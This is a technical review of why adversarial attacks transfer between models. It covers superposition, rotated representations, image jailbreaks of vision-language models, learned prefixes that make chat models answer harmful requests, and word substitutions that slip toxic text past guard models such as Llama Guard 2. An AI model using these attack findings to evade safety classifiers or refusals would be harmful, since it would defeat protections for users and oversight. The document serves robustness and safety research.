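A newer explanation starts with how networks store what they have learned. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than its layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are not all at right angles. Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other. If concept i is active with strength aᵢ and has the unit direction vᵢ, the network's reading of concept j is

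aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum is the interference. It usually stays small because few concepts are active at once in ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If 100 other concepts each overlap with concept j by 0.1, raising every concept by 0.05 raises the reading of j by 0.05 directly and by another 0.5 through interference.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was active, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip when the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition. Many of the adversarially trained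 networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis think this may depend on how the features are arranged.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet-18, is less direct. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activations down into a small number of active features, and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct. They take this as a sign of less superposition. The result would also be expected if Ilyas and colleagues are right, because adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile features and so leaves fewer features to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition directly in a real network, so they couldn't test whether it causes vulnerability there.

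Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, extended the idea to the transfer of attacks between models. In their artificial task, each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct label after every attack and count an error only when the network's answer differed from it. A network turns the input x into a representation h = Wₑx with fewer dimensions than there are classes, then gives each class c the score w_c · h.

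The best attack from class j to class k follows in a few steps. The attacker wants to raise the difference between the two scores, (w_k − w_j) · h. A perturbation δ changes the representation by Wₑδ, so it changes the difference by

(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

As with any linear classifier, the best δ of a given length points along the gradient, so

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j).

In this task, the encoder gives all evidence for class i roughly the same direction vᵢ, so the attack changes that evidence in proportion to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j). If the class directions were all at right angles, the attack would change only the evidence for j and k. With superposition, it also changes the evidence for classes unrelated to either.

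As an illustration, suppose two networks each represent four classes in two dimensions, using two pairs of opposite directions at right angles to each other. Network P places cat opposite car and dog opposite ship. Network Q places cat opposite ship and dog opposite car. A class's score is its own evidence minus that of its opposite. The best attack on P from "cat" to "dog" lowers the evidence for cat and ship and raises the evidence for dog and car, all by the same amount, here 0.2:

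| | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence before the attack | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Evidence after the attack | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |
| P's scores before | 1.0 | 0.3 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| P's scores after | 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Q's scores before and after | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |

The correct label is still "cat", but P now outputs "dog". Q's scores stay the same because the changes cancel out in its arrangement. The best attack on P therefore has no effect on Q, even though both networks are vulnerable.

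Whether the attack transfers depends on the angles between the class directions. If a third network had P's arrangement rotated by 45 degrees, all the dot products would be the same and the attack would work on it exactly as it does on P. Its activations would be different, however, which matters for attacks made directly on a network's activations.

Stevinson and colleagues argue that correlations in the data determine the arrangement. Interference does the most harm between concepts that often occur together, so training tends to place them at right angles. If pictures often contained both a cat and a ship, the two concepts would keep cancelling out in Q, and training would push Q towards an arrangement like P's. To test this, they varied the correlations and compared 45 pairs of networks per condition, with the networks in each pair trained from different random starting weights.

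| Correlations in the training data | Effect on the arrangement | Transfer rate (± standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Varies freely between networks | 5% ± 5 |
| Each class tends to occur with one partner | Partners at right angles, the rest free | 33% ± 18 |
| Classes form a ring in which neighbours tend to occur together | Nearly the same in every network | 98% ± 11 |

When the representation had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks at each tested size produced no adversarial examples. The 5% result also shows that two networks with the same architecture, trained on data from the same source, can share almost no weaknesses if the data do not determine the arrangement.

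Standard gradient attacks on these networks found directions close to those the formula gives, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because the formula describes the gradient of a linear network and the attacks follow the gradient.

Stevinson and colleagues ran a harder test on image classifiers. They inserted a narrow layer before the final step of a vision transformer and used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack from one class to another would affect the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. The network with the 2-dimensional layer classified 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 89.3% for the network with the 10-dimensional layer. Interference between class directions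 therefore explains a lot in severely compressed networks and little in one with normal accuracy. In a network without a narrow layer, strong weight decay (a common penalty on large weights) raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 by making the network use fewer dimensions.

The overlaps between class directions were similar in networks trained from different starting weights, as this explanation of transfer requires. This evidence is indirect, because the 5%, 33% and 98% figures all come from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. For example, Goodfellow and colleagues' logistic regression on 3s and 7s was easy to fool, although it had no hidden layer in which to compress anything.

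### Two vulnerable models with nothing in common

One could suppose that any two models that are accurate on the same task and easy to attack will share adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues examined this idea on the task of telling 3s from 7s, and first found a case that supports it. They moved each digit a distance of 4 towards the other class, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This needs no source model at all, yet it reduced accuracy on every type of model they tried:

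| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The shift provably fools a model on some inputs if the model's internal features roughly preserve the shift's direction and the model relies on that direction enough. The linear and quadratic models met these conditions, so any two accurate models of these types will share some adversarial examples on this task. The same approach worked on malware detection for Android apps, using 1,000 yes-or-no features. Changing fewer than 10 of them on average lowered a linear model's accuracy from over 94% to 65%.

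Tramèr and colleagues then altered the digits so that transfer failed. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. A linear model can't use this signal, because neither pixel alone predicts the class. A quadratic model can multiply the two values, and the sign of the product identifies the digit perfectly. Both models were still easy to fool, the linear one with ordinary gradient perturbations and the quadratic one with changes to the signs of the central pixels. Neither perturbation worked on the other model, although over 60% had transferred between these types of model before the alteration. An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

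This result shows that shared vulnerability is not enough for transfer. It is compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' explanation only because the third premise fails here. The data contain two sets of fragile features, and each model relies on a different one. Gradient alignment describes the result correctly but does not predict it, because the angle between the gradients can be measured only after both models are trained. Superposition explains little here, because the difference comes from what each type of model can compute. The altered digits are artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this.

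### Slightly robust source models

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, found that a small amount of adversarial training makes a source model's attacks transfer better. If transfer comes from shared non-robust features, one might expect the opposite, because adversarial training teaches the source model to ignore such features. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 to withstand perturbations up to various L2 limits, then used them as source models for attacks with an L2 norm of up to 2 on standard networks with other architectures. Transfer was best when the training limit was only about 1/16. The improvement was slight for untargeted attacks but large for targeted ones, which had mostly failed with an ordinary source model. Transfer declined again when the source models were much more robust.

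The conflict with Ilyas and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because whether a feature is robust depends on the size of the perturbation. The best source model was trained with perturbations of size 1/16, and the attacks were 32 times as large, at size 2. A feature can easily withstand the smaller change and fail under the larger one. Light adversarial training may remove the most fragile features, which tend to be specific to one network, and leave somewhat sturdier ones that many networks share.

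Springer and colleagues tested whether slightly robust networks have more widely shared features. They rebuilt the test images so that mainly one chosen network's features were still related to the correct label, then tested a separately trained standard network on them. It recognised 58.3% of the images built from another standard network's features, 79.9% of those built from the features of a network trained against perturbations of up to 1/16, and 56.3% when that limit was 1.

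They also propose that non-robust features are often small parts of visible ones, such as the texture of a dog's nose, rather than unrelated quirks of the dataset. To test this, they trained a network on perturbed images relabelled by a fixed rule, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, and tested it on rebuilt images in which only robust features were useful. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, it scored 22% to 25%, about twice the chance level of 11%. On CIFAR-10, it scored only 11% to 14% once the images came from networks with any adversarial training, against a chance level of 10%. The evidence for the proposal is reasonable on ImageNet but weak on CIFAR-10.

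Gradient alignment is a compatible explanation. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler source models transfer better, and light adversarial training may similarly improve transfer by smoothing local irregularities in the gradient. It is unclear what effect to expect from superposition. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced superposition in their small networks but largely preserved its geometry, and Stevinson and colleagues leave the effect of adversarial training on that geometry as a question for future work.

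### Perturbations that influence people

The human visual system has neither the architecture nor the training data of an image classifier. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations could transfer to it anyway. They made targeted perturbations against ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They showed the images to 38 people for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by random patterns that cut visual processing short. In each session, people chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

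In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers for a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, that had been perturbed towards one of them. They chose that answer more often than chance for all three pairs of classes (cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage). Loss of image quality alone can't explain this, because it would not favour either answer.

In another condition, the correct answer was available. People made more mistakes on the perturbed pictures than on either the originals or pictures to which Elsayed and colleagues had added the same perturbation upside down. The second difference was highly significant for pets and vegetables but borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Most people, but not all, did worse on the perturbed pictures than on the upside-down controls (22 of 35 for pets, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables).

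The result supports explanations based on the data, because people and networks have little in common apart from the visible world they learned from. But it is not evidence that people respond to the invisible patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments, because people could see these perturbations, which changed pixel values by 32 of 255 brightness steps, or 40 when neither answer was correct. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations disrupted object edges and altered textures, and that they looked more like the target class when made with more networks. Aiming for transfer to many models may therefore favour features that also mean something to people. With unlimited viewing time, people generally still recognised the original object.

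### Rival causes and levels of description

Gradient alignment is compatible with the other explanations. If features in the data or the arrangement of concepts make two models similar, their gradients will tend to align, and the formula then approximates the effect of a small step. An attacker or defender who can measure the angle between the gradients doesn't need to know which of these caused it.

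The non-robust features and superposition explanations partly describe the same process. In both, regularities in the data push separately trained networks towards similar solutions. Gorton and Lewis also offer a superposition account of the relabelling experiment. In their account, a new network learns something useful from the perturbations because they consist of overlapping pieces of useful features.

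Ilyas and colleagues attribute the fragility to patterns in the data that a small change to the image can reverse. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it depends on the network, because the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a direction of its own and fragile in one that makes it overlap with others. Ilyas and colleagues obtained a more robust network by changing only the training data, while Stevinson and colleagues eliminated adversarial examples by giving networks enough dimensions. But the second experiment used a task in which every input value was legitimate evidence for a class, so the data contained no hidden fragile patterns for a wider network to learn. Photographs probably contain many such patterns, and more dimensions would not stop a network from using them.

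A decisive experiment would vary superposition in a realistic image classifier while keeping its data and accuracy the same, then measure transfer. If fragile patterns in the data are the main cause, perturbations should still transfer between networks with little superposition. If interference is the main cause, those networks should be harder to fool, and transfer between networks with more superposition should depend on how similarly they arrange their features. Stevinson and colleagues' experiment with narrow layers comes close to this, but on CIFAR-10 the narrowest layers also reduced accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

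Overfitting and useful features can each explain why a single model is vulnerable, and Nakkiran showed that both occur. Overfitting is a much weaker explanation of transfer, because the perturbations he designed to exploit one network's peculiarities fooled a new network less than 2% of the time.

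## Why attacks on internal representations usually do not transfer

An attacker can change a network's input or directly change the activations the network computes from that input. The second requires control of the running model, which an outsider lacks even if the safety classifier reads activations.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that changes to inputs and changes to activations also transfer differently. Models trained on similar data compute similar functions of the input, so an input change that harms one model often harms another. But two models can compute the same function with very different activations, so a change fitted to one model's activations may be meaningless in the other's.

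### Two networks with the same function

Suppose a network turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and outputs the score w·φ(x). A second network transforms the representation by an invertible matrix Q and compensates in its weights:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x) and w̃ = Qᵀw.

Its score is the same, because Q cancels:

w̃·φ̃(x) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x).

This holds for every input, including every perturbed one, so any input change has exactly the same effect on both networks.

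Now suppose the attacker adds a change δ to the activations instead. The first network's score becomes w·φ(x) + w·δ, and the second network's becomes

w̃·(φ̃(x) + δ) = w·φ(x) + w·Qδ.

A change δ has the same effect on both networks only if w·Qδ = w·δ. This holds for every δ only if Qᵀw = w. Gupta and colleagues present the two conditions as equivalent, but only the first is needed for a particular change to have the same effect.

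In a two-dimensional example, one network represents an input as (2, 1) and has weights (1, 0), so its score is 2. A second network has the same representation and weights rotated by a quarter turn, so it represents the input as (−1, 2), has weights (0, 1), and also gives a score of 2. Adding (−2, 0) to each network's activations lowers the first score to 0 but leaves the second at 2. If the attacker instead changes the input so that the first representation becomes (0, 1), the second becomes (−1, 0), and both scores fall to 0.

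An attack can succeed without having the same effect on both networks, as long as it moves the score past the threshold. If Q simply multiplied everything by 10, the change would have ten times the effect on the second network. Gupta and colleagues therefore calculated how much of the effect typically remains when Q is a random rotation or reflection. For a given length, the most effective change to the first network's activations points along w. The transfer ratio is its effect on the second network divided by its effect on the first:

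R = w·Qw / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. A random rotation sends w in a random direction, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given one. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about

√(2/(πH)).

This is 0.08 for 100 dimensions, 0.035 for 512 and 0.012 for 4,096, a common size for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At a ratio of 0.012, the attacker would need a change about 80 times as long to have the same effect on the second network. Even that works only half the time, because R is as likely to be negative as positive, and when R is negative, the change moves the second network's score the wrong way.

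In Gupta and colleagues' formula, quadrupling the number of dimensions, H, halves the average ratio. This is a slower decline than the exponential one they describe, although the chance of a large ratio does fall exponentially. With 4,096 dimensions, by their bound, the chance of keeping at least a tenth of the effect, in either direction, is below 3 in a billion.

### Rotation and superposition

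This result may seem to conflict with the superposition account, in which attacks transfer because networks arrange their concepts in similar ways. However, that account concerns changes to the input. Stevinson and colleagues derived the best input change from class j to class k as Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j), where Wₑ is the matrix that turns the input into the representation. In the transformed network, this matrix becomes Q⁻¹Wₑ and the class weights become Qᵀw_j and Qᵀw_k. The best input change is then

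(Q⁻¹Wₑ)ᵀ Qᵀ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

the same as before.

The interference between concepts also stays the same. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the vulnerability of small networks more than tripled as superposition formed. The paper derived its attacks from WᵀW, the table of dot products between the networks' feature directions, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Input attacks can therefore transfer between networks that have the same angles between concepts, whereas activation attacks also require the concepts to point in the same directions. Nothing in Stevinson and colleagues' task favours particular directions, so two of their networks could have all the same angles but completely different directions.

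Rotated copies of real language models also exist. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for compressing language models, relies on a theorem that the activations passed between a transformer's blocks can undergo a rotation with no change to the output, if the weights change to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) works this out for a block of the form

F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x),

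where σ is a nonlinear function. If the incoming activations are Qx instead of x, replacing W_in with W_inQᵀ cancels the rotation before σ acts. Replacing W_out with QW_out then restores it, so the block outputs QF(x). One common component, LayerNorm, breaks this for arbitrary rotations. It subtracts the average of the activations, which gives special treatment to the direction in which all activations are equal.

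A developer could therefore run a rotated copy of the model that answers every prompt exactly as the original does. Activation attacks made for the original would mostly fail on the copy. Gupta and colleagues suggest that scrambling weights like this might serve as a defence. It would not protect against altered prompts or images, because the copy computes the same function.

### Tests on image classifiers and language models

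Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that separately trained networks differ by more than a rotation, so they also tested the idea on real models. They trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers, differing only in random seed, to about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They then took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen class. In some runs they added the perturbation to the pixels, and in others to the activations at layer 1, 5, 7 or 9.

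Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the other networks as on the source networks, or slightly less well. Activation perturbations also worked on the source networks but were much less successful on the others. Those at layer 1 transferred best, perhaps because the networks' representations have not yet diverged much there. Using up to seven source networks at once did not noticeably improve transfer. If the networks use unrelated directions, adding source networks would not help, because there is no shared direction to exploit.

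The pixel attacks may have transferred more often because they were allowed to make large changes, with limits ranging from 0.25 to 1 per pixel value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was 64 brightness steps, four times the limit in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and the largest would have let the attack replace the whole image. Some of the perturbed images might then really have looked like the new class. However, these large limits don't explain why the activation attacks failed to transfer.

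For language models, Gupta and colleagues used learned prefixes. A language model uses its own table to convert each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector. A learned prefix is a series of vectors (80 in this study) that researchers insert before the prompt's vectors. It need not correspond to any words, so nobody could type it. The researchers optimised prefixes to make one model answer harmful requests, then inserted them into other models with vectors of the same length. They grouped eight models by vector length (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions) and attacked each model five times. A judge model rated how much the answers helped with the harmful request, from 1 to 5.

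The prefixes almost never worked on the other models and mostly did not increase harmful output at all. But their success on the source model varied a lot between runs, and a prefix that barely works on the model it was made for is a poor test of transfer. Gupta and colleagues list this as a limitation.

A further experiment strengthens the result. The researchers fine-tuned one 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved copies during training to get 13 closely related models. Prefixes consistently transferred between these models, and many worked as well on the new model as on the source. The same kind of attack can therefore transfer when the models' activations are similar.

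To measure how alike they were, Gupta and colleagues ran 100 texts through the models and compared the activations in two ways:

| | Fine-tuned copies of one model | Independently developed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average cosine between two models' representations of the same text | Above 0.9 | Below 0.05 |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | Above 0.99 | About 0.4 to 0.99 |
| Transfer of learned prefixes | Consistent | Almost none |

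CKA compares the dot products among one model's representations with those among the other's, so rotating either model's activations does not change the score. Some pairs of independently developed models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA although their cosines were close to zero, as one would expect if the models arrange texts similarly but in different directions. This evidence is only suggestive, because the CKA formula that Gupta and colleagues give does not subtract the average representation. A large component common to all texts could push the score towards 1 even if the rest had little in common.

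### Image attacks on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and text and answers in text. In many of these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a projector converts those into vectors a language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. Researchers have tried to make pictures that cause these models to answer requests they would normally refuse. These experiments test a model's own refusals, not a separate safety classifier.

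*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 40 models with public weights. The researchers made jailbreak images to attack 30 of these models individually and three groups of eight. Every image worked on the models it was made to attack, including on new requests, but had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model.

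They then tested four more closely related models, which started from identical weights and had overlapping training data. A picture made on one of them raised the other three models' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. Transfer also weakened as a single model continued training. After three passes through the data, the model scored about 40% on a picture made after the first pass, compared with about 30% without an attack. When the researchers used eight close relatives of the target as source models, transfer was nearly complete for every target except one, which had an extra first stage of training that changed only the projector. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that the way visual information enters the language model is critical to transfer.

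In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) found a similar failure in Chameleon, which converts pictures into tokens and processes them together with text. Pictures made on the 7-billion-parameter version did not produce an unsafe answer to any of 80 test requests on the 30-billion-parameter version. On LLaVA-1.6, which has a separate vision encoder, they succeeded on 10% of requests, just one request more than the 8.8% that LLaVA answered unsafely without any attack.

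Rando and colleagues' finding of zero transfer is weaker evidence than it appears. One of their two sets of images stopped working even on the source model when that model ran in its normal form, so it was unlikely to transfer. The larger Chameleon was also very hard to attack by any method. It refused 98.8% of the requests when no attack was used, and text attacks developed on the smaller version succeeded on at most 6.3%. The contrast with text attacks is clearer on LLaVA, where the best one raised the success rate to 41.3%.

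Two later studies report more transfer. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), which repeated an earlier study, tested attacks that make the model give one chosen output, a different goal from that of Schaeffer and colleagues. These attacks transferred much better between models with similar vision encoders, and their success varied drastically otherwise. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested attacks with the same goal as Schaeffer and colleagues and reported transfer to other models. It attributes failures to overfitting to the source model.

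| Study | Goal of the attack | Relation between the models | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Harmful answers to many requests | Same encoder or same language model | Little or none |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Harmful answers to many requests | Same starting weights, overlapping data | Partial |
| Rando and colleagues | Harmful answers to many requests | Larger version, or a different design | None, or one extra request in 80 |
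| *Revisiting CroPA* | A chosen output | Similar encoders | Higher than between dissimilar encoders |
| *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* | Harmful answers to many requests | Different models | Reported |

The attack's goal may explain why similar encoders helped in *Revisiting CroPA*, while even a shared encoder did not help Schaeffer and colleagues. If two models use an identical encoder, an altered picture produces the same disturbed vectors in both. An attack that steers the language model to a single chosen output may survive a change of projector more easily than one that makes it answer many different harmful requests. An attack that only spoils the answer should survive more easily still. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, attacked captions and answers to questions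 about pictures, and concluded that the damage arises mainly in the vision encoder, so two models with the same encoder would probably share much of it.

A perturbation that disturbs one encoder's representations may not even disturb those of a different encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that two encoders treated different regions of the same picture as important, so a perturbation concentrated on one encoder's regions could miss the other's. The regions important to an encoder on its own also differed from those LLaVA relied on when writing its answer.

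Only the result in the last row of the table directly challenges the 2024 failures. Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly did not rule out transferable attacks, so the newer result contradicts only a stronger reading of their paper. Effect sizes are hard to compare because studies use different judges. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), a study of text attacks, warns that weaker judges tend to overestimate transfer significantly. Gupta and colleagues add that several earlier reports of transfer concerned generally toxic output, or images made for a single purpose rather than for any request. They leave open which of these differences matters most.

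### Is an image an input or a representation?

Gupta and colleagues explain the 2024 failures by treating text as the real input to a vision-language model and a picture as a change to its activations. In their own tests, the success rate of text attacks on held-out vision-language models ranged from 0 to 100%. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, distinguishes text from pictures because text enters through a shared tokenizer, which splits it into discrete units, while a picture enters through a projector specific to each model.

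They support this by comparing models' internal vectors for 100 ordinary pictures. No two models had similar vectors just after the projector, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model had very similar ones. When the researchers optimised changes to the projector's output instead of the picture, the attacks transferred. Transfer therefore seems to fail at the projector.

The thought experiment does not by itself explain why altered pictures fail to transfer. The attacker gives both models the same altered picture file, so if the two projectors differed only by a rotation that later layers undid, the picture would work equally well on both models. The models must therefore compute different functions of the pixels, at least for adversarial pictures. Different projector outputs are good evidence of this when the models share nearly the same language model, because the same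 layers cannot undo two different rotations. Training makes such models respond similarly to ordinary pictures, but nothing makes them do so for adversarial ones.

Image classifiers don't have to respond the same way to adversarial pictures either, yet attacks often transfer between them. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that their own attacks had too much freedom. They estimate that there are about 10^2,000,000 possible pictures of the size they used, compared with at most about 10^100 possible texts in a typical text attack. Making one picture for eight models took about as many steps as making one for a single model, which suggests that one picture can hold many separate solutions. But image classifiers also accept an enormous number of possible pictures, so freedom alone can't fully explain the difference. The more demanding goal probably contributes too.

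Chameleon is a difficult case for the distinction between text and pictures because it turns both into discrete tokens. Rando and colleagues found that its picture attacks did not transfer, although one might expect them to transfer better because the pictures are handled more like inputs. This is a weak test, however, because the larger model resisted text attacks. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the Chameleon models also represent pictures too differently for attacks to transfer, but they did not test early-fusion models like these.

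*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that text attacks are also more likely to transfer between models with more similar representations. This is compatible with the thought experiment, in which input attacks transfer perfectly only because the two networks compute exactly the same function. Real language models compute different functions, and those that arrange concepts similarly are likely to respond more similarly to an altered prompt.

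## Transfer and shared errors among text safety classifiers

An attacker can't change text by tiny amounts the way they can change pixels in an image. A gradient shows which direction to move a token's vector to change a guard model's answer, but there is rarely a real token at the resulting point, so the attacker has to use a nearby one. That token may have less effect or change the message's meaning.

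### When an altered text counts as a transferred example

The correct label for an altered text depends on its meaning, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a message, while rewording "I will hurt you" as "I am going to injure you" changes several words and is still a threat.

The correct label also depends on the policy. Two image classifiers that disagree about whether a photograph shows a dog cannot both be right, but a hate speech filter can correctly allow an insult that a filter against all rude language correctly blocks. An altered text has therefore transferred from filter A to filter B only if it violates both policies, both filters blocked the original, and both allow the altered version.

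People also use the word "transfer" for results that involve no altered text at all:

| Observation | Altered text? | Better name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One altered text gets past two filters that both caught the original | Yes | Transfer |
| Two filters miss the same text as its author first wrote it | No | Shared errors |
| A filter catches fewer violating prompts in a new collection than in an old one | No | Poor generalisation |

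Poor performance on new prompts, shared errors on ordinary text, and transfer of adversarial examples can each occur without the others. A filter may do badly on new prompts that another filter catches easily, and two filters that rarely miss the same ordinary text may still both miss a text that someone has altered.

### Word substitutions tried on Llama Guard 2

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) tested whether adversarial examples transfer between text classifiers. They fine-tuned the language models BERT (110 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million) to recognise toxic text. They trained one version of each on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written Wikipedia comments, and another on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They then used gradients to choose word substitutions that reversed a classifier's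 answer, and tested the altered texts on Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta.

In one example, replacing "observations" with "terms" made the classifier miss a sentence that still called its reader an imbecile. In another, changing "USA" to "us" made a classifier flag a harmless complaint about the immigration system. Both changes preserve the meaning, but the study reports no human check of the other examples.

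The transfer rate is the share of examples that fooled the source model and that Llama Guard 2 classified correctly before the change and wrongly after it:

| Source model and data | Llama Guard 2's accuracy on the originals | Transfer rate, all examples | Transfer rate, toxic texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 90.5% | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 90.5% | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 68.5% | 14.6% | 42.2% |
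| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 68.5% | 8.3% | 30.8% |

Llama Guard 2 missed most of the toxic Jigsaw comments before they were altered, so the low transfer rates on Jigsaw don't show robustness. It recognised only about 6.5% of them because its policy does not cover ordinary rudeness. The attacked set held 583 toxic and 6,817 harmless comments, so it caught about 38 of the toxic ones and missed about 545. None of those 545 could count as transferred, since Llama Guard 2 had already misclassified the originals. A filter that allowed every comment would be 92.1% accurate on this set, slightly better than Llama Guard 2, and would have a transfer rate of zero.

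The attack on BERT produced 5,026 successful examples from the Jigsaw data, of which at most 583 can have been toxic. At least 88% were therefore harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, rather than attempts to evade a filter. Such false alarms matter to an operator, but they don't measure how often prohibited text gets through.

The toxic-text column is closer to what an evader cares about. Its Jigsaw figures come from very few comments, and the two percentages are consistent with 10 out of 38 and 7 out of 37. With samples that small, chance alone could move the BERT figure by about 14 percentage points either way.

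Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that transfer depends on the dataset and not on the architecture, but their results don't support the claim about architecture. On both datasets, examples made on BERT transferred about 1.7 times as often as those made on RoBERTa. Among toxic texts, using BERT instead of RoBERTa raised the transfer rate by a factor of 1.4, and using ToxiGen instead of Jigsaw raised it by a factor of 1.6, so the two effects were of similar size. BERT's higher rate may come partly from the attack method, which used BERT to propose substitute words for every classifier. Llama Guard 2 was the only target, so the experiment can't show whether the target's architecture matters. The overall rates do differ between datasets, but much of that difference probably reflects which texts Llama Guard 2's policy covers.

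A direct attack on Llama Guard 2, using the model's weights, succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts, while attacks without access to the weights succeeded 31% to 42% of the time. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call this transfer "negligible" in one place and "non-trivial" in another. The lower rate is still high enough to matter to someone trying to get hateful text past the filter.

The same study proposes a defence that has the Jigsaw problem in another form. It switches off the attention heads (components that pass information between words) that contribute most to the classifier's errors on adversarial examples. Switching off two of the 144 heads in the RoBERTa Jigsaw classifier corrected 73% of the adversarial examples, at a cost of 0.6 percentage points of ordinary accuracy. But about 92% of the comments in these tests were harmless. When Furniturewala and Zubiaga varied the mixture,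 the result changed completely:

| Share of toxic comments in the test | Gain on adversarial examples | Loss on ordinary comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 87.1 points | 1.7 points |
| 50% | 48.6 points | 19.5 points |
| 90% | 9.9 points | 36.9 points |

If this trend continues to 100%, the gain on toxic texts is about zero. The defence mainly made the classifier more permissive. It corrected the classification of the harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but caught almost none of the toxic comments that had evaded detection.

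Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on chat models' own refusals in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They found that transfer correlates with how strongly a request activates the model's internal direction for refusal, how far the added text pushes activations away from that direction, and how far it shifts them perpendicular to it. Transfer correlates only weakly with how similar the requests are in meaning.

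### Guard models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Nobody had optimised the new prompts against a source model, so this comparison tests generalisation rather than transfer.

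The two sets differ in more than novelty. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, against at most 7% of the new ones, so a guard model that allows nearly everything would appear to collapse on the new set without having become any worse at recognising harm. Young also gives each model's accuracy on all 935 harmful prompts, 135 of which were new. That is enough to estimate the rates for harmful prompts alone, with ranges that allow for any result on the ten harmless new prompts:

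| Guard model | All prompts, public | All prompts, new | Harmful only, public | Harmful only, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
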